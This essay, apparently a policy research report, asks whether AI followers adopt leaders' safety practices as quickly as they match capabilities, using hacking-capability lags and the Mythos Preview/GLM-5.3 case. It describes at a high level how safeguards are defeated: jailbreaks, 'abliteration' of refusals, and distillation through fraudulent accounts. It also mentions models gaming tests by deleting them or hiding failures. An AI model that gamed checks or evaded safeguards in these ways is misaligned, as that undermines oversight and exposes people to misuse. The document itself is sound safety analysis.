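# Whether AI safety practices spread as fast as AI capabilities

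## Leaders, followers and the safety practices in question

In July 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model from the Beijing company Z.ai, performed about as well as leading American models released four to six months earlier. The model answered sensitive questions about biology far more often than the American models CAISI tested alongside it.

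Companies a few months behind the best AI developers keep catching up with what the best models can do, but they don't necessarily adopt the leaders' safety practices as quickly. Training a model to write good software does not teach it to refuse a request for a computer virus, and a company can do both kinds of training without testing its next model for dangers before releasing it.

### Who leads and who follows

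A leader is a developer whose models are among the most capable in the world at a given date. A fast follower is a developer that matches a leader's capability within months. Companies can gain or lose either status over time.

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI are leaders by any standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, identifies Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the capabilities index kept by the research group Epoch AI. Google's place is less settled. In October Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, wrote that Google's Gemini was the closest it had been to the frontier since February, which implies that it was further behind in the months between. A month later Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, called the next Gemini an impressive improvement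 but still overrated. Google is a leader under the definition above, which requires only that a developer be among the most capable, but a stricter definition could exclude it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert seems to use a stricter one. A heading in Lambert (2026), *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a first tier and Gemini and Elon Musk's xAI in a second.

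A company can be near the frontier with one product and some months behind with another, as Meta's releases show. In October it launched a family of models that it says can compete at the frontier, as Fried (2026) reported in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*. Lambert judged them very strong on traditional benchmarks, behind only one of Anthropic's models. Within days Meta also released Muse Spark Open, a weaker model that anyone can download.

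The fast followers include companies in the United States, Europe and China. In the United States, Amazon (2026) released Ergo on 1 December, and Reflection, a younger company, has built Beam. Europe's main entrant is Mistral, in Paris, which published Large 4 in October. According to *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026), Mistral trained it on its own computing cluster in France, which one of its vice-presidents described as a fraction of what competitors use. China has the most fast followers, with Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, all releasing strong systems during 2026. In early December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the newest Kimi about three months behind the best publicly available closed model and Ergo about six months behind it.

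For much of the year, nearly all the fast followers among developers of downloadable models were Chinese companies. Lambert estimated that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, both from October, more than twenty downloadable Chinese models would have ranked ahead of the best Western one. A follower might lack a protection that the leaders have because of its country, its budget or its decision to give its model away, and nobody could tell which while nearly all the followers were Chinese companies giving their models away. The newer American and French releases make a better comparison possible.

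### Open and closed weights

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps them private, and customers use the model by sending requests to the company's service. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines open-weight models as those whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are closed, while Large 4 and GLM-5.2 are open.

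An open-weights release discloses less than an open-source one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI. An outsider can therefore run and alter such a model but cannot fully retrace how its developer produced it, including any safety training.

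Customers have good reasons to want a model's weights. Some want to run the model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data, the reason Amazon gives for publishing Ergo's weights. Others fear losing access. In June 2026 a US export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks, and Nolan reports that Mistral's customers in finance, manufacturing and health care now ask above all for continuity. AISI says that certain kinds of safety research also require the weights.

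A company that publishes a model's weights gives up much of its control over the model. It cannot monitor what people do with their copies, cut off a user who turns out to be a criminal, or recall the model when someone finds a flaw. A licence restores little of this control. Meta attached an acceptable-use policy to Muse Spark Open and required large businesses to negotiate separate terms, but Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

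Many prominent followers publish their models' weights, but not all do. Meta's strongest models, for instance, are closed. A follower that keeps its weights private can use nearly every protection a leader uses. If a follower with open weights lacks one of these protections, it may have been slow to adopt it, or it may have chosen to release its model in a way that prevents the protection from working, and these two problems need different remedies.

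### Three kinds of practice that might spread

Alignment is the degree to which a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. Suppose an engineer asks a coding model to repair a program that fails its tests. The model can fix the fault, or it can delete the tests. Training that rewards only the absence of failed tests will reinforce both. Alignment methods change the training so that the model learns to do what the engineer meant. In one widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict those judgements, then adjusts the main model until the second model scores its answers highly. If the people comparing answers cannot tell a real repair from a faked one, the training will reward faked repairs too.

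Safeguards address a different worry, that users will misuse the model. Most customers would like a model that follows every instruction, but a few could use it to cause harm, so developers limit what users can get from it.

One way is to use a model-level safeguard, a protection trained into the model itself, most often a habit of refusing dangerous requests. Mistral describes guardrails of this kind in Large 4, meant to distinguish defensive security work from attacks. The model should help a company find vulnerabilities in its own software but refuse to help a stranger exploit them. Users try to get around such training with jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model answer requests it was trained to refuse. Someone who has the model's weights doesn't need jailbreaks. CAISI points to "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's refusals, and AISI considers refusal training easy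 to reverse in many cases once the weights are public.

A system-level safeguard is a protection placed around a hosted model, such as a filter on requests and answers, a monitoring team that looks for suspicious patterns, or the power to ban an account. If a customer asks a hosted chatbot how to make a virus spread more easily, a separate program can recognise the subject and block the reply, even if the chatbot itself would have answered. These safeguards depend on the developer controlling access. When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it tried to compensate in part for losing that control. The model's documentation, which Lambert quotes, describes extra safety training for use "as a standalone model without system guardrails", and advises deployers to add guardrails suited to their purpose.

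CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched on, as the public gets them. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added safeguards, as a person who had downloaded the model might. The gap in answers to biological questions therefore reflects both Z.ai's training and the effect of running the model outside Z.ai's servers. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own hosted service, which might have refused more. CAISI's set-up is the right one for judging the risk of a downloadable model, but it gives weaker evidence of how much effort Z.ai puts into safety.

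Safeguards also block legitimate work. After a break-in in July, staff at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, tried to use Anthropic's models in their response. The models refused much of the work, Nolan reports, and the team switched to an open model from Z.ai. A follower might therefore choose to have its models refuse less than the leaders' models do, so a low number of refusals is not always a sign of neglect.

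The third kind of practice binds the company. A frontier safety framework is a company's published set of rules for testing its models for severe dangers and for what it will do when a model crosses a limit. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Many of the commitments have an "if-then" form. For example, a company might promise that if its tests cannot rule out that a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon, it will not release the model without additional safeguards. In 2025, several companies could not rule this out and added safeguards before release.

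A company can hold back a model for safety reasons without having a framework that requires it. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would withhold the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). This is a fair example of a follower adopting a leader's practice. A framework would also commit the company to doing the same next time, even if a rival might be about to release something better. Most such commitments remain voluntary, as Bengio and colleagues note, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of these practices into law.

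### Four sources of risk

These practices might prevent harm from four sources. Misuse is deliberate harm by a person with a model's help, such as fraud or an attack on a hospital's computers. Misalignment is harm from a model's own behavior when it departs from what its developers and users intended, such as hiding a failure from the person checking its work. Accidents are harms caused by simple error, such as a model giving the wrong dose for a medicine. Concentrated power is the danger that a company, a government or a small group uses AI to gain control that nobody else can check.

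Bengio and colleagues divide the field a little differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both unreliable answers and the loss of human control over AI. Separating the two is useful because better alignment training is the natural remedy for a model that deceives its users, while a model that is merely mistaken may need more testing and a person to check the result. The systemic risks they describe centre on jobs and human autonomy, and in a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, adds the concentration of power.

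The practices do not correspond one-to-one with the risks. Safeguards work mainly against misuse. Alignment methods work against misalignment and can also prevent some accidents. A framework can cover any danger the company chooses to include. None of the three does much about concentrated power, since a filter that stops customers does not restrain the company that owns the model.

If a new company matches the leaders' capabilities and has equally good protections, a would-be attacker gains little, because the new model refuses roughly what the existing ones refuse. More developers therefore need not mean more danger. If the protections arrive a year late, the attacker has a year to use a model that will help, and the other models' refusals matter much less, because one such model is enough. A second unprotected newcomer adds less to this danger than the first, though its model may be cheaper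 or better at a particular kind of attack. The risk from misalignment and accidents grows more steadily, because each badly trained model does harm roughly in proportion to how much people use and trust it.

The delay also limits how long everyone else has to prepare. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to use the most capable closed systems to repair their software, before the same abilities become available without the same safeguards. Preparation would be less urgent if followers' models were well protected when released, at least for as long as those protections held.

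The risk of concentrated power is a reason to want more developers. A follower that catches up reduces the leaders' advantage even if its safeguards are weak, so evidence that safety lags behind capability would not be enough to show that the world is safer with fewer developers.

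## How a safety lag is measured against a capability lag

Four dates are enough to tell whether safety lags behind capability for any one ability. For the ability to write working attacks on software, two of the dates are when a leader's model reaches that ability and when the leader puts a matching safeguard into effect, such as a filter that blocks requests for attacks. The other two are when a follower's model later reaches the same ability and when the follower adds a similar filter, if it does.

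The capability lag is how long after the leader a follower reaches a dangerous ability, and the safety lag is how long after the leader it puts the safeguard for that ability into effect. The public has more reason to care about the unprotected interval, the time when a developer's model has the ability without the safeguard.

### From two lags to one interval

Count in months from the day the leader reaches the ability, and let D be the number of months the leader then takes to add the safeguard. If the safety lag is S, the follower adds its own safeguard in month D + S. If the capability lag is C, the follower reaches the ability in month C. The follower's unprotected interval, U, runs from month C to month D + S, so

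U = (S − C) + D

The term in brackets is how much longer the follower takes on safety than on capability. D is the leader's own delay, which the follower repeats if it copies the leader while staying a constant time behind.

Suppose a leader's model can write working attacks in January and the leader adds a filter in March. A follower's model reaches that capability in July, and the follower adds its filter in December. The capability lag is six months, the safety lag is nine, and the leader's delay is two. The formula gives an unprotected interval of 9 − 6 + 2 = 5 months, the time from July to December. A negative result would mean that the follower had its safeguard ready before its model could write working attacks, so the unprotected interval would be zero.

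A long safety lag is therefore harmless if the capability lag is longer. A company two years behind the leaders in capability can adopt their filters eighteen months late and still have them before its models are capable enough to need them. But a follower that copies safety as fast as it copies capability can still leave people exposed. If the leader took six months to protect its model, the follower's model will also go unprotected for six months.

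Because the capability lag is subtracted, followers that catch up faster leave their models unprotected for longer unless they also adopt safeguards faster. For example, if a follower still takes ten months to adopt each new safeguard, as it did in 2025, but its capability lag has fallen from eight months to five, its models now go unprotected for three months longer.

Measuring the two lags requires choosing which event each of the four dates refers to. For misuse, the natural date for an ability is when people outside the company can first use it. For a model that deceives its own developer, the relevant date is when the company's staff start relying on it, which may be weeks or months earlier. Outsiders seldom know that earlier date, so nearly all published lags are measured from one public release to another. If the leaders adopt a safety practice at different times, the safety lag should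 be measured from the first leader's adoption, which means the other leaders can have a safety lag too.

### How far behind the followers are

The best measurements of capability lag concern hacking. In July 2026, AISI reported that leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

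AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. Each model got five attempts at each task. The other was a set of simulated company networks, which a model had to attack from start to finish without help. The network AISI describes in most detail, "The Last Ones", has about twenty machines, and the attack requires 32 steps in sequence. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it.

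CAISI used a single scale to compare 35 models across 15 benchmarks. It assigned each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumed that the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. It then chose the values that best fit the models' results. On CAISI's published scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, which raises a 50% chance of solving a task to about 91%. A model's lag is the number of months between its release and that of the earlier American model with the same score.

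| Tester | Ability | Follower's model | Comparable leader's model | Capability lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, all benchmarks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
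| CAISI | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |

The two institutes used different methods and both estimated a four-month lag for GLM-5.2's hacking ability, which is some reason to trust the figure. The longer lag on simulated networks is based on fewer tests, and AISI treats it as weaker evidence. A model may also stall in a long attack because it fails to keep following its plan, even if it has the hacking skill to continue.

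These figures are for Chinese models with open weights, because those were the strongest open models at the time. They may not hold for Mistral or Amazon, or for a follower that keeps its weights private. Raschka estimated that Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind the best closed model. That lag is in the same range, but the estimate is of general ability.

The lag also differs widely between abilities, which a single number doesn't show. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, level with Claude Opus 4.8, a model well above it on CAISI's scale. On a private test of moving programs from one programming language to another, it scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI wrote this test itself, so no developer could have trained on the answers. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on it than even Opus 4.6, so it was more than four months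 behind in that kind of software engineering. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, so a lag calculated from a developer's own claims can be shorter than one that outsiders measure.

Safeguards can also distort the measurement of capability. If a leader's model refuses half the tasks in a hacking test, it will look less capable than it is, and the follower will seem closer. CAISI avoided this by testing the American models' abilities with their system-level safeguards switched off. AISI says it probably underestimates the open models slightly, which would make the gap look wider, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

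Neither institute adjusted the lag for price. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. A criminal with a fixed budget can make more attempts with the cheaper model, so for that person the effective lag may be shorter than four months.

The capability lag also depends on the threshold chosen for the dangerous ability. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the two institutes' joint tests of it. The model completed all 32 steps of the attack "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. If the threshold is finishing that attack at least once, Moonshot had reached it by July. But when tested on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages inside Chrome, Kimi K3 never ran code of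 its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious result the test records. The most capable models did so on about 20. If that is the threshold, Moonshot had not reached it. The sensible threshold is the ability that prompted the leader to add a safeguard, because otherwise the capability lag and the safety lag measure progress towards different things.

### Which of the leader's safeguards to compare

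By the time a follower reaches a given level of capability, the leader usually has a stronger model with stronger protections. One could compare the follower's protections with those the leader had at the same level of capability, or with those the leader has now. A fair test makes both comparisons, because their results can differ and each corrects a fault in the other.

Comparing models at the same capability keeps the danger constant. A leader may put strict controls on a new model because it can do things its predecessors could not. It would be unreasonable to criticise a follower for leaving those controls off a model that cannot do the same things. But if the leader protected its own model of the same capability and the follower did not, the follower has less of an excuse, because it could read about the danger and the remedies that the leader had to work out.

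A capability is arguably less dangerous when a later model reaches it, because defenders have had months to repair their software and criminals may already have another model that does the job. This argument is reasonable for hacking, where a repaired flaw is of no further use to an attacker. It is weaker for biology, because the human body's vulnerabilities can't be fixed the way software flaws can.

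Comparing a follower's safeguards with the leader's present ones reflects the choice an attacker faces, because an attacker chooses among the models available today and the leader's past safeguards don't affect that choice. Attackers also find new jailbreaks. A filter that stopped every jailbreak known in February may stop few of those in circulation by June, so a follower that launches in June with an exact copy of February's filter gets less protection from it than the leader did.

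CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 allow a partial comparison with both the leaders' current safeguards and those of equally capable models. The American models whose safeguards CAISI tested included Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were more capable than GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.6, which was its equal at hacking. If GLM-5.2 did worse than Opus 4.6, its safeguards would be weaker at the same level of hacking ability. But CAISI tested the version of Opus 4.6 available to the public in mid-2026. Anthropic can change the filters around a hosted model at any time, so the model's protections then were not necessarily those it had in February. CAISI did not test the safeguards of GPT-5.2, the leader's model closest to GLM-5.2 in overall ability. For dangers outside hacking, CAISI's results are therefore closer to a comparison with the leaders' current protections than to one at equal capability.

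### A worked case: Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

In 2026, a leading AI developer and then a follower each held back a model because it was too good at hacking, and both dates are public.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release, as Chmura (2026) recounts in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. After finding a flaw in a program, an attacker must write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do what the attacker wants. A serious attack usually chains several exploits together. Earlier models could find flaws, but Anthropic's staff worried most that Mythos Preview could also turn flaws into exploits and combine those into a complete attack.

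Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and more than 40 other organisations, and Anthropic set aside $100 million in credits for them to use the model. The members were to find and fix flaws in their own software before this or a similar model became widely available.

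Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its weights late that month, after a two-week delay. Axios reported that during the delay Z.ai let only selected security partners use the model, in controlled environments. KrASIA, a business news site, reported that Z.ai at first limited the most sensitive hacking functions to those partners and to verified users. According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

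These dates can be used in the formula only if GLM-5.3 had reached the ability that worried Anthropic. Anthropic's own researchers think it had. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) says that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits without human help. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open models look dangerous, but it has no obvious commercial interest in telling customers that a cheaper rival has caught up.

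Test scores from other sources roughly agree. CAISI measured Mythos Preview at 57% on ExploitBench, the benchmark of Chrome flaws. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), reports 54% for GLM-5.3, close to Mythos Preview and far above the 24% it reports for the older GLM-5.2. Z.ai ran the test itself, and its set-up may be a little generous, since CAISI's July assessment scored GLM-5.2 at 21%. GLM-5.3 was still well behind the leaders' newest models, which scored 77% and 78% on the same card. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports a similar finding from the security firm Irregular in October. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, which was the firm's best recorded result for an openly available model but trailed the leading models.

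Z.ai therefore reached about the level of Mythos Preview 129 days after Anthropic announced it, a capability lag of a little over four months. This was much faster than earlier trends suggested. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. Had that trend continued, a follower four to seven months behind it would have matched Mythos Preview between March and June 2027. Z.ai did so in August 2026 with the same underlying model as GLM-5.2, and all of the improvement came from further training in the two months after GLM-5.2's release. According to the card, the hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", although Axios reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise.

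If the safeguard is the decision to withhold a model because of its hacking ability, Anthropic adopted it on 7 April and Z.ai on 14 August, so the safety lag is 129 days, the same as the capability lag. Anthropic's own delay is zero because it never offered Mythos Preview to the public without restrictions. Z.ai's unprotected interval is therefore 129 − 129 + 0 = 0 days.

The two lags had to be equal because each company announced the restriction together with its model. For any practice that takes effect at launch, a follower that adopts it at all will appear to adopt it on time. The dates show that Z.ai adopted the idea with its first model that clearly called for it, but not how much of the practice it adopted.

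#### The same practice in name

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, also from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the permanent approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. For two weeks, Z.ai controlled who could use GLM-5.3. It gave up that control over downloaded copies when it published the weights, as it had acknowledged at launch that it would.

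The formula assumes that a safeguard stays in place once a company has adopted it. If it lapses, the time after the lapse also counts toward the unprotected interval. If the safeguard is that only vetted users can reach this ability, Z.ai met it from 14 August until late August and has not met it since. By early December the unprotected interval had lasted more than three months, and it has no end date because Z.ai cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. The model card records about 410,000 downloads in one month. Some of those will be repeat or automated downloads, but a small fraction of the total would be enough to put the model beyond anyone's control.

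The date of adoption is useful evidence of whether Z.ai's managers take hacking risks seriously, but the content of the practice matters far more for judging the danger to a hospital's computers. The weights were unavailable for two weeks in August, which made no difference to someone planning an attack in October.

The two weeks may still have done some good. Neither company claimed that restriction would keep such abilities from criminals permanently. Fasano and colleagues describe Project Glasswing as a head start for defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The head start lasted until anyone could download a comparable model, so its length was the capability lag of about four months plus the two weeks that Z.ai held its model back. Anthropic controlled only when the head start began, because it ended when Z.ai published its weights. If Z.ai had waited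 six months before publishing them, defenders would have had more than twice as long to prepare.

Z.ai disputes that restricting access is safer. In a news report on the launch, Baptista and Chen describe its argument that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, which a few closed-model companies would otherwise control. The argument has some merit, since the maintainer of a widely used free program may never be invited to a scheme like Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. But it supports wide access for defenders more strongly than it supports publishing the weights two weeks after the announcement, because Z.ai could have kept offering the model to verified users. The argument also shows that any measure of a safety lag assumes the leader's practice is worth copying. If a follower has a good reason to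 reject that practice, a long lag is not evidence of carelessness.

The result also depends on treating building exploits as the dangerous ability. In the same model card, GLM-5.2 scores 77% on CyberGym, a benchmark of finding known flaws, and Opus 4.8 scores 78%. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2's weights in June with no comparable delay. If finding flaws at that level had justified withholding a model, Z.ai's unprotected interval would have begun in June, two months before it adopted any restriction. The later start date is fairer here because Anthropic was most concerned about building exploits, and GLM-5.2 was far weaker at that than Mythos Preview.

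### Cases where the dates are missing or misleading

Many followers have never adopted a given safety practice, so we know only the minimum length of their safety lag. If a leader introduced a safeguard twelve months ago and a follower still lacks it, the lag is at least twelve months. Statisticians call such an observation censored, and leaving censored cases out makes the average lag look much shorter than it is. If, out of five followers, one copied the safeguard after three months, another after five, and the other three still lack it after a year, the average lag among the two adopters is four months, but the median for all five is at least twelve.

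Minimum lags also grow simply because time passes. A practice that a leader introduced last month has a minimum lag of at most a month, even if no follower ever copies it, so shorter minimum lags for recent practices don't show that followers are adopting them faster. A better comparison is the share of followers that adopted each practice within a fixed period after the leader, such as six months, excluding practices introduced more recently than that.

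A company can promise a framework and never publish it, or describe a filter that it has not switched on. The safety lag should therefore run until the practice takes effect, not just until it is announced. GLM-5.3 is a less clear-cut case. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai announced systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as well as training to make it reject malicious tasks. Of these, only the training comes with the downloaded weights. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attacks, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This result comes from a competitor, so an independent test would be more convincing. If it is right, Z.ai did put a safeguard into effect in August, but one so weak that counting it as the same practice would make the safety lag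 look much shorter than it was.

Some safety practices, such as monitoring users and banning them, are impossible for a model with open weights. The safety lag for these practices is infinite, and including it in an average would make the average meaningless. It is better to record these cases separately, as consequences of the decision to publish the weights. If the model already has the dangerous ability, the unprotected interval starts on the date of that decision. The developer may still apply all of these protections to its own hosted version of the model, perhaps after only a short lag. A company like Z.ai can therefore have two safety lags for the same model, one for its customers and one for everybody who has a copy. It can also keep its next model closed, so the infinite lag applies to the published model and not to the company.

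A safety lag can also close because the leader abandons a practice. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK's AI Security Institute, the first time it had bypassed that body, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. A follower that had never sent a model to the institute would have been behind Anthropic on this practice in August and level with it after the release, at least for the newest models, even though the follower had done nothing and no model had become safer. A leader that weakens a written pledge closes the gap in the same way.

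When a leader abandons a safety practice, one way to keep followers from appearing to catch up is to keep measuring their lag from the date the leader first put the practice into effect. This works as long as the practice was a good one. If the leader dropped a test because it turned out to be useless, followers' lag should not keep growing because they didn't copy it. Someone therefore has to judge whether the abandoned practice was worth keeping.

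The unprotected interval is less vulnerable to this problem. The formula uses the leader's dates, but the result depends only on when the follower's model became dangerous and when the follower's protection arrived, so the leader cannot shorten the interval by dropping a safeguard. Dropping it does give the leader an unprotected interval of its own if its models still have the dangerous ability and nothing replaces the safeguard.

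## What gets copied along with a capability

A follower may adopt a safeguard months after a leader because it did not want the safeguard sooner, or because the safeguard was hard to copy. The argument that safety is harder to copy than capability has four premises. First, companies can copy capability from outside. Second, distillation, the cheapest way to do so, trains one model on another's outputs without passing on the other model's caution. Third, much of a leader's safety depends on the work of its staff, which a rival cannot download. Fourth, a follower that publishes its weights loses the safeguards that need a hosted service. If all four hold, safety will lag behind capability even at a follower that cares about safety as much as the leaders do.

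### Alignment methods are published too

Capabilities spread beyond a company when its researchers publish papers, its engineers take jobs with rivals, or others build on a model whose weights are public. They also spread through distillation, which requires only access to the finished model. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and calls distillation the core of such companies' development strategy.

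The leaders publish their alignment methods as well, and followers have used them. Training on human feedback goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips looked better. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's language models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Meta used it for Llama 2 in July 2023 and Alibaba for its first Qwen models that September, about a year and a half after OpenAI's paper. Direct preference optimization, a cheaper variant that doesn't need a second model to predict people's judgements, spread faster. Stanford researchers published it in May 2023, and Mistral used it in a model released that December.

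Followers had a commercial reason to adopt this method. People preferred the answers of OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained on feedback, to those of a model more than a hundred times larger without such training. Any company selling a chatbot would want answers that people prefer, so the method's spread is only weak evidence that followers adopt techniques whose main benefit is safety.

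Training on written principles took longer to spread, and its purpose changed as it spread. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and revise its own answers according to a list of principles, then used a model instead of people to compare answers. They wanted to train a harmless assistant with less human labelling. Two years later, DeepSeek reported using the approach for its V3 model and credited it with better results on subjective evaluations, which mostly concern the quality of answers.

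The third method is less useful to a company that only wants a better product. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) described how OpenAI teaches a model the text of a safety policy and trains it to work out which rules apply before it answers. Within four months, academics had copied the idea. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reported that training small DeepSeek models on a thousand examples of such reasoning raised their safety scores by about 40% on average and reduced their reasoning ability by about 1%. DeepSeek could presumably have done the same training before releasing the models.

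Developers can still make mistakes when they use published methods. A paper seldom includes the company's data or its record of what failed. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tried two ways of making a small Qwen model safer with prompts from a public safety dataset. Before training, the model complied with 49% of the requests in SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that models are supposed to refuse. Direct preference optimization reduced this to 31%, but training the model to imitate example answers raised it to 77%. Companies that know the same methods also apply them to different degrees. On the same test, Mistral's Small 3.2 complied with 54% of requests and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with 29%.

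The first premise is therefore true of capability, but it mostly applies to alignment too. A follower's engineers can read how to train either a capable model or a cautious one.

### What distillation transfers

In distillation, the follower writes a large set of prompts, sends them to the teacher and collects the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict each answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. For a prompt *x* and a teacher's answer made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the training minimises

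L = −Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where q is the probability that the student assigns to the token the teacher actually wrote. Every term in the sum comes from a prompt the follower chose. If the prompts are all about repairing programs and analysing spreadsheets, the teacher has nothing to refuse and the student sees no refusals. If the teacher does refuse a prompt, the follower can throw the answer away, since it is useless for learning to program.

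Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The main targets were reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. Anthropic argued that models distilled from Claude were unlikely to keep its safeguards, but the post reports no test of this. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) went further and said that companies had released distilled models without proportionate safeguards.

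OpenAI has made similar accusations. It told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs, according to the law and policy site Just Security. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt that began in July to extract the private reasoning its models produce before answering. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed Moonshot for wide-scale distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the White House had already accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable, while defending legitimate distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the accusations and says that companies in both countries commonly distil models, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson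 Answers Reporter's Question*. Even if the accusations are true, they mainly show that followers copied skills.

DeepSeek's use of Claude suggests that a follower can copy caution when it wants to. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's staff used accounts to ask Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to steer away from censored subjects. They also had Claude grade answers against written criteria. A follower could use the same procedure to reward its model for refusing to help with a biological weapon.

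#### Whether refusals pass to the student

In the most direct experiment, *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) trained small Qwen and Gemma models to refuse any request that contained a trigger, such as certain common words inserted at random, and to answer everything else normally. These teachers refused 99% and 100% of requests with the trigger. Students trained on the teachers' answers to ordinary instructions refused about 1%, hardly more than before that training. Knowledge transferred much more easily. When the researchers instead trained teachers on difficult science questions, students that saw only the teachers' answers to unrelated instructions gained nearly five percentage points on a test of such questions.

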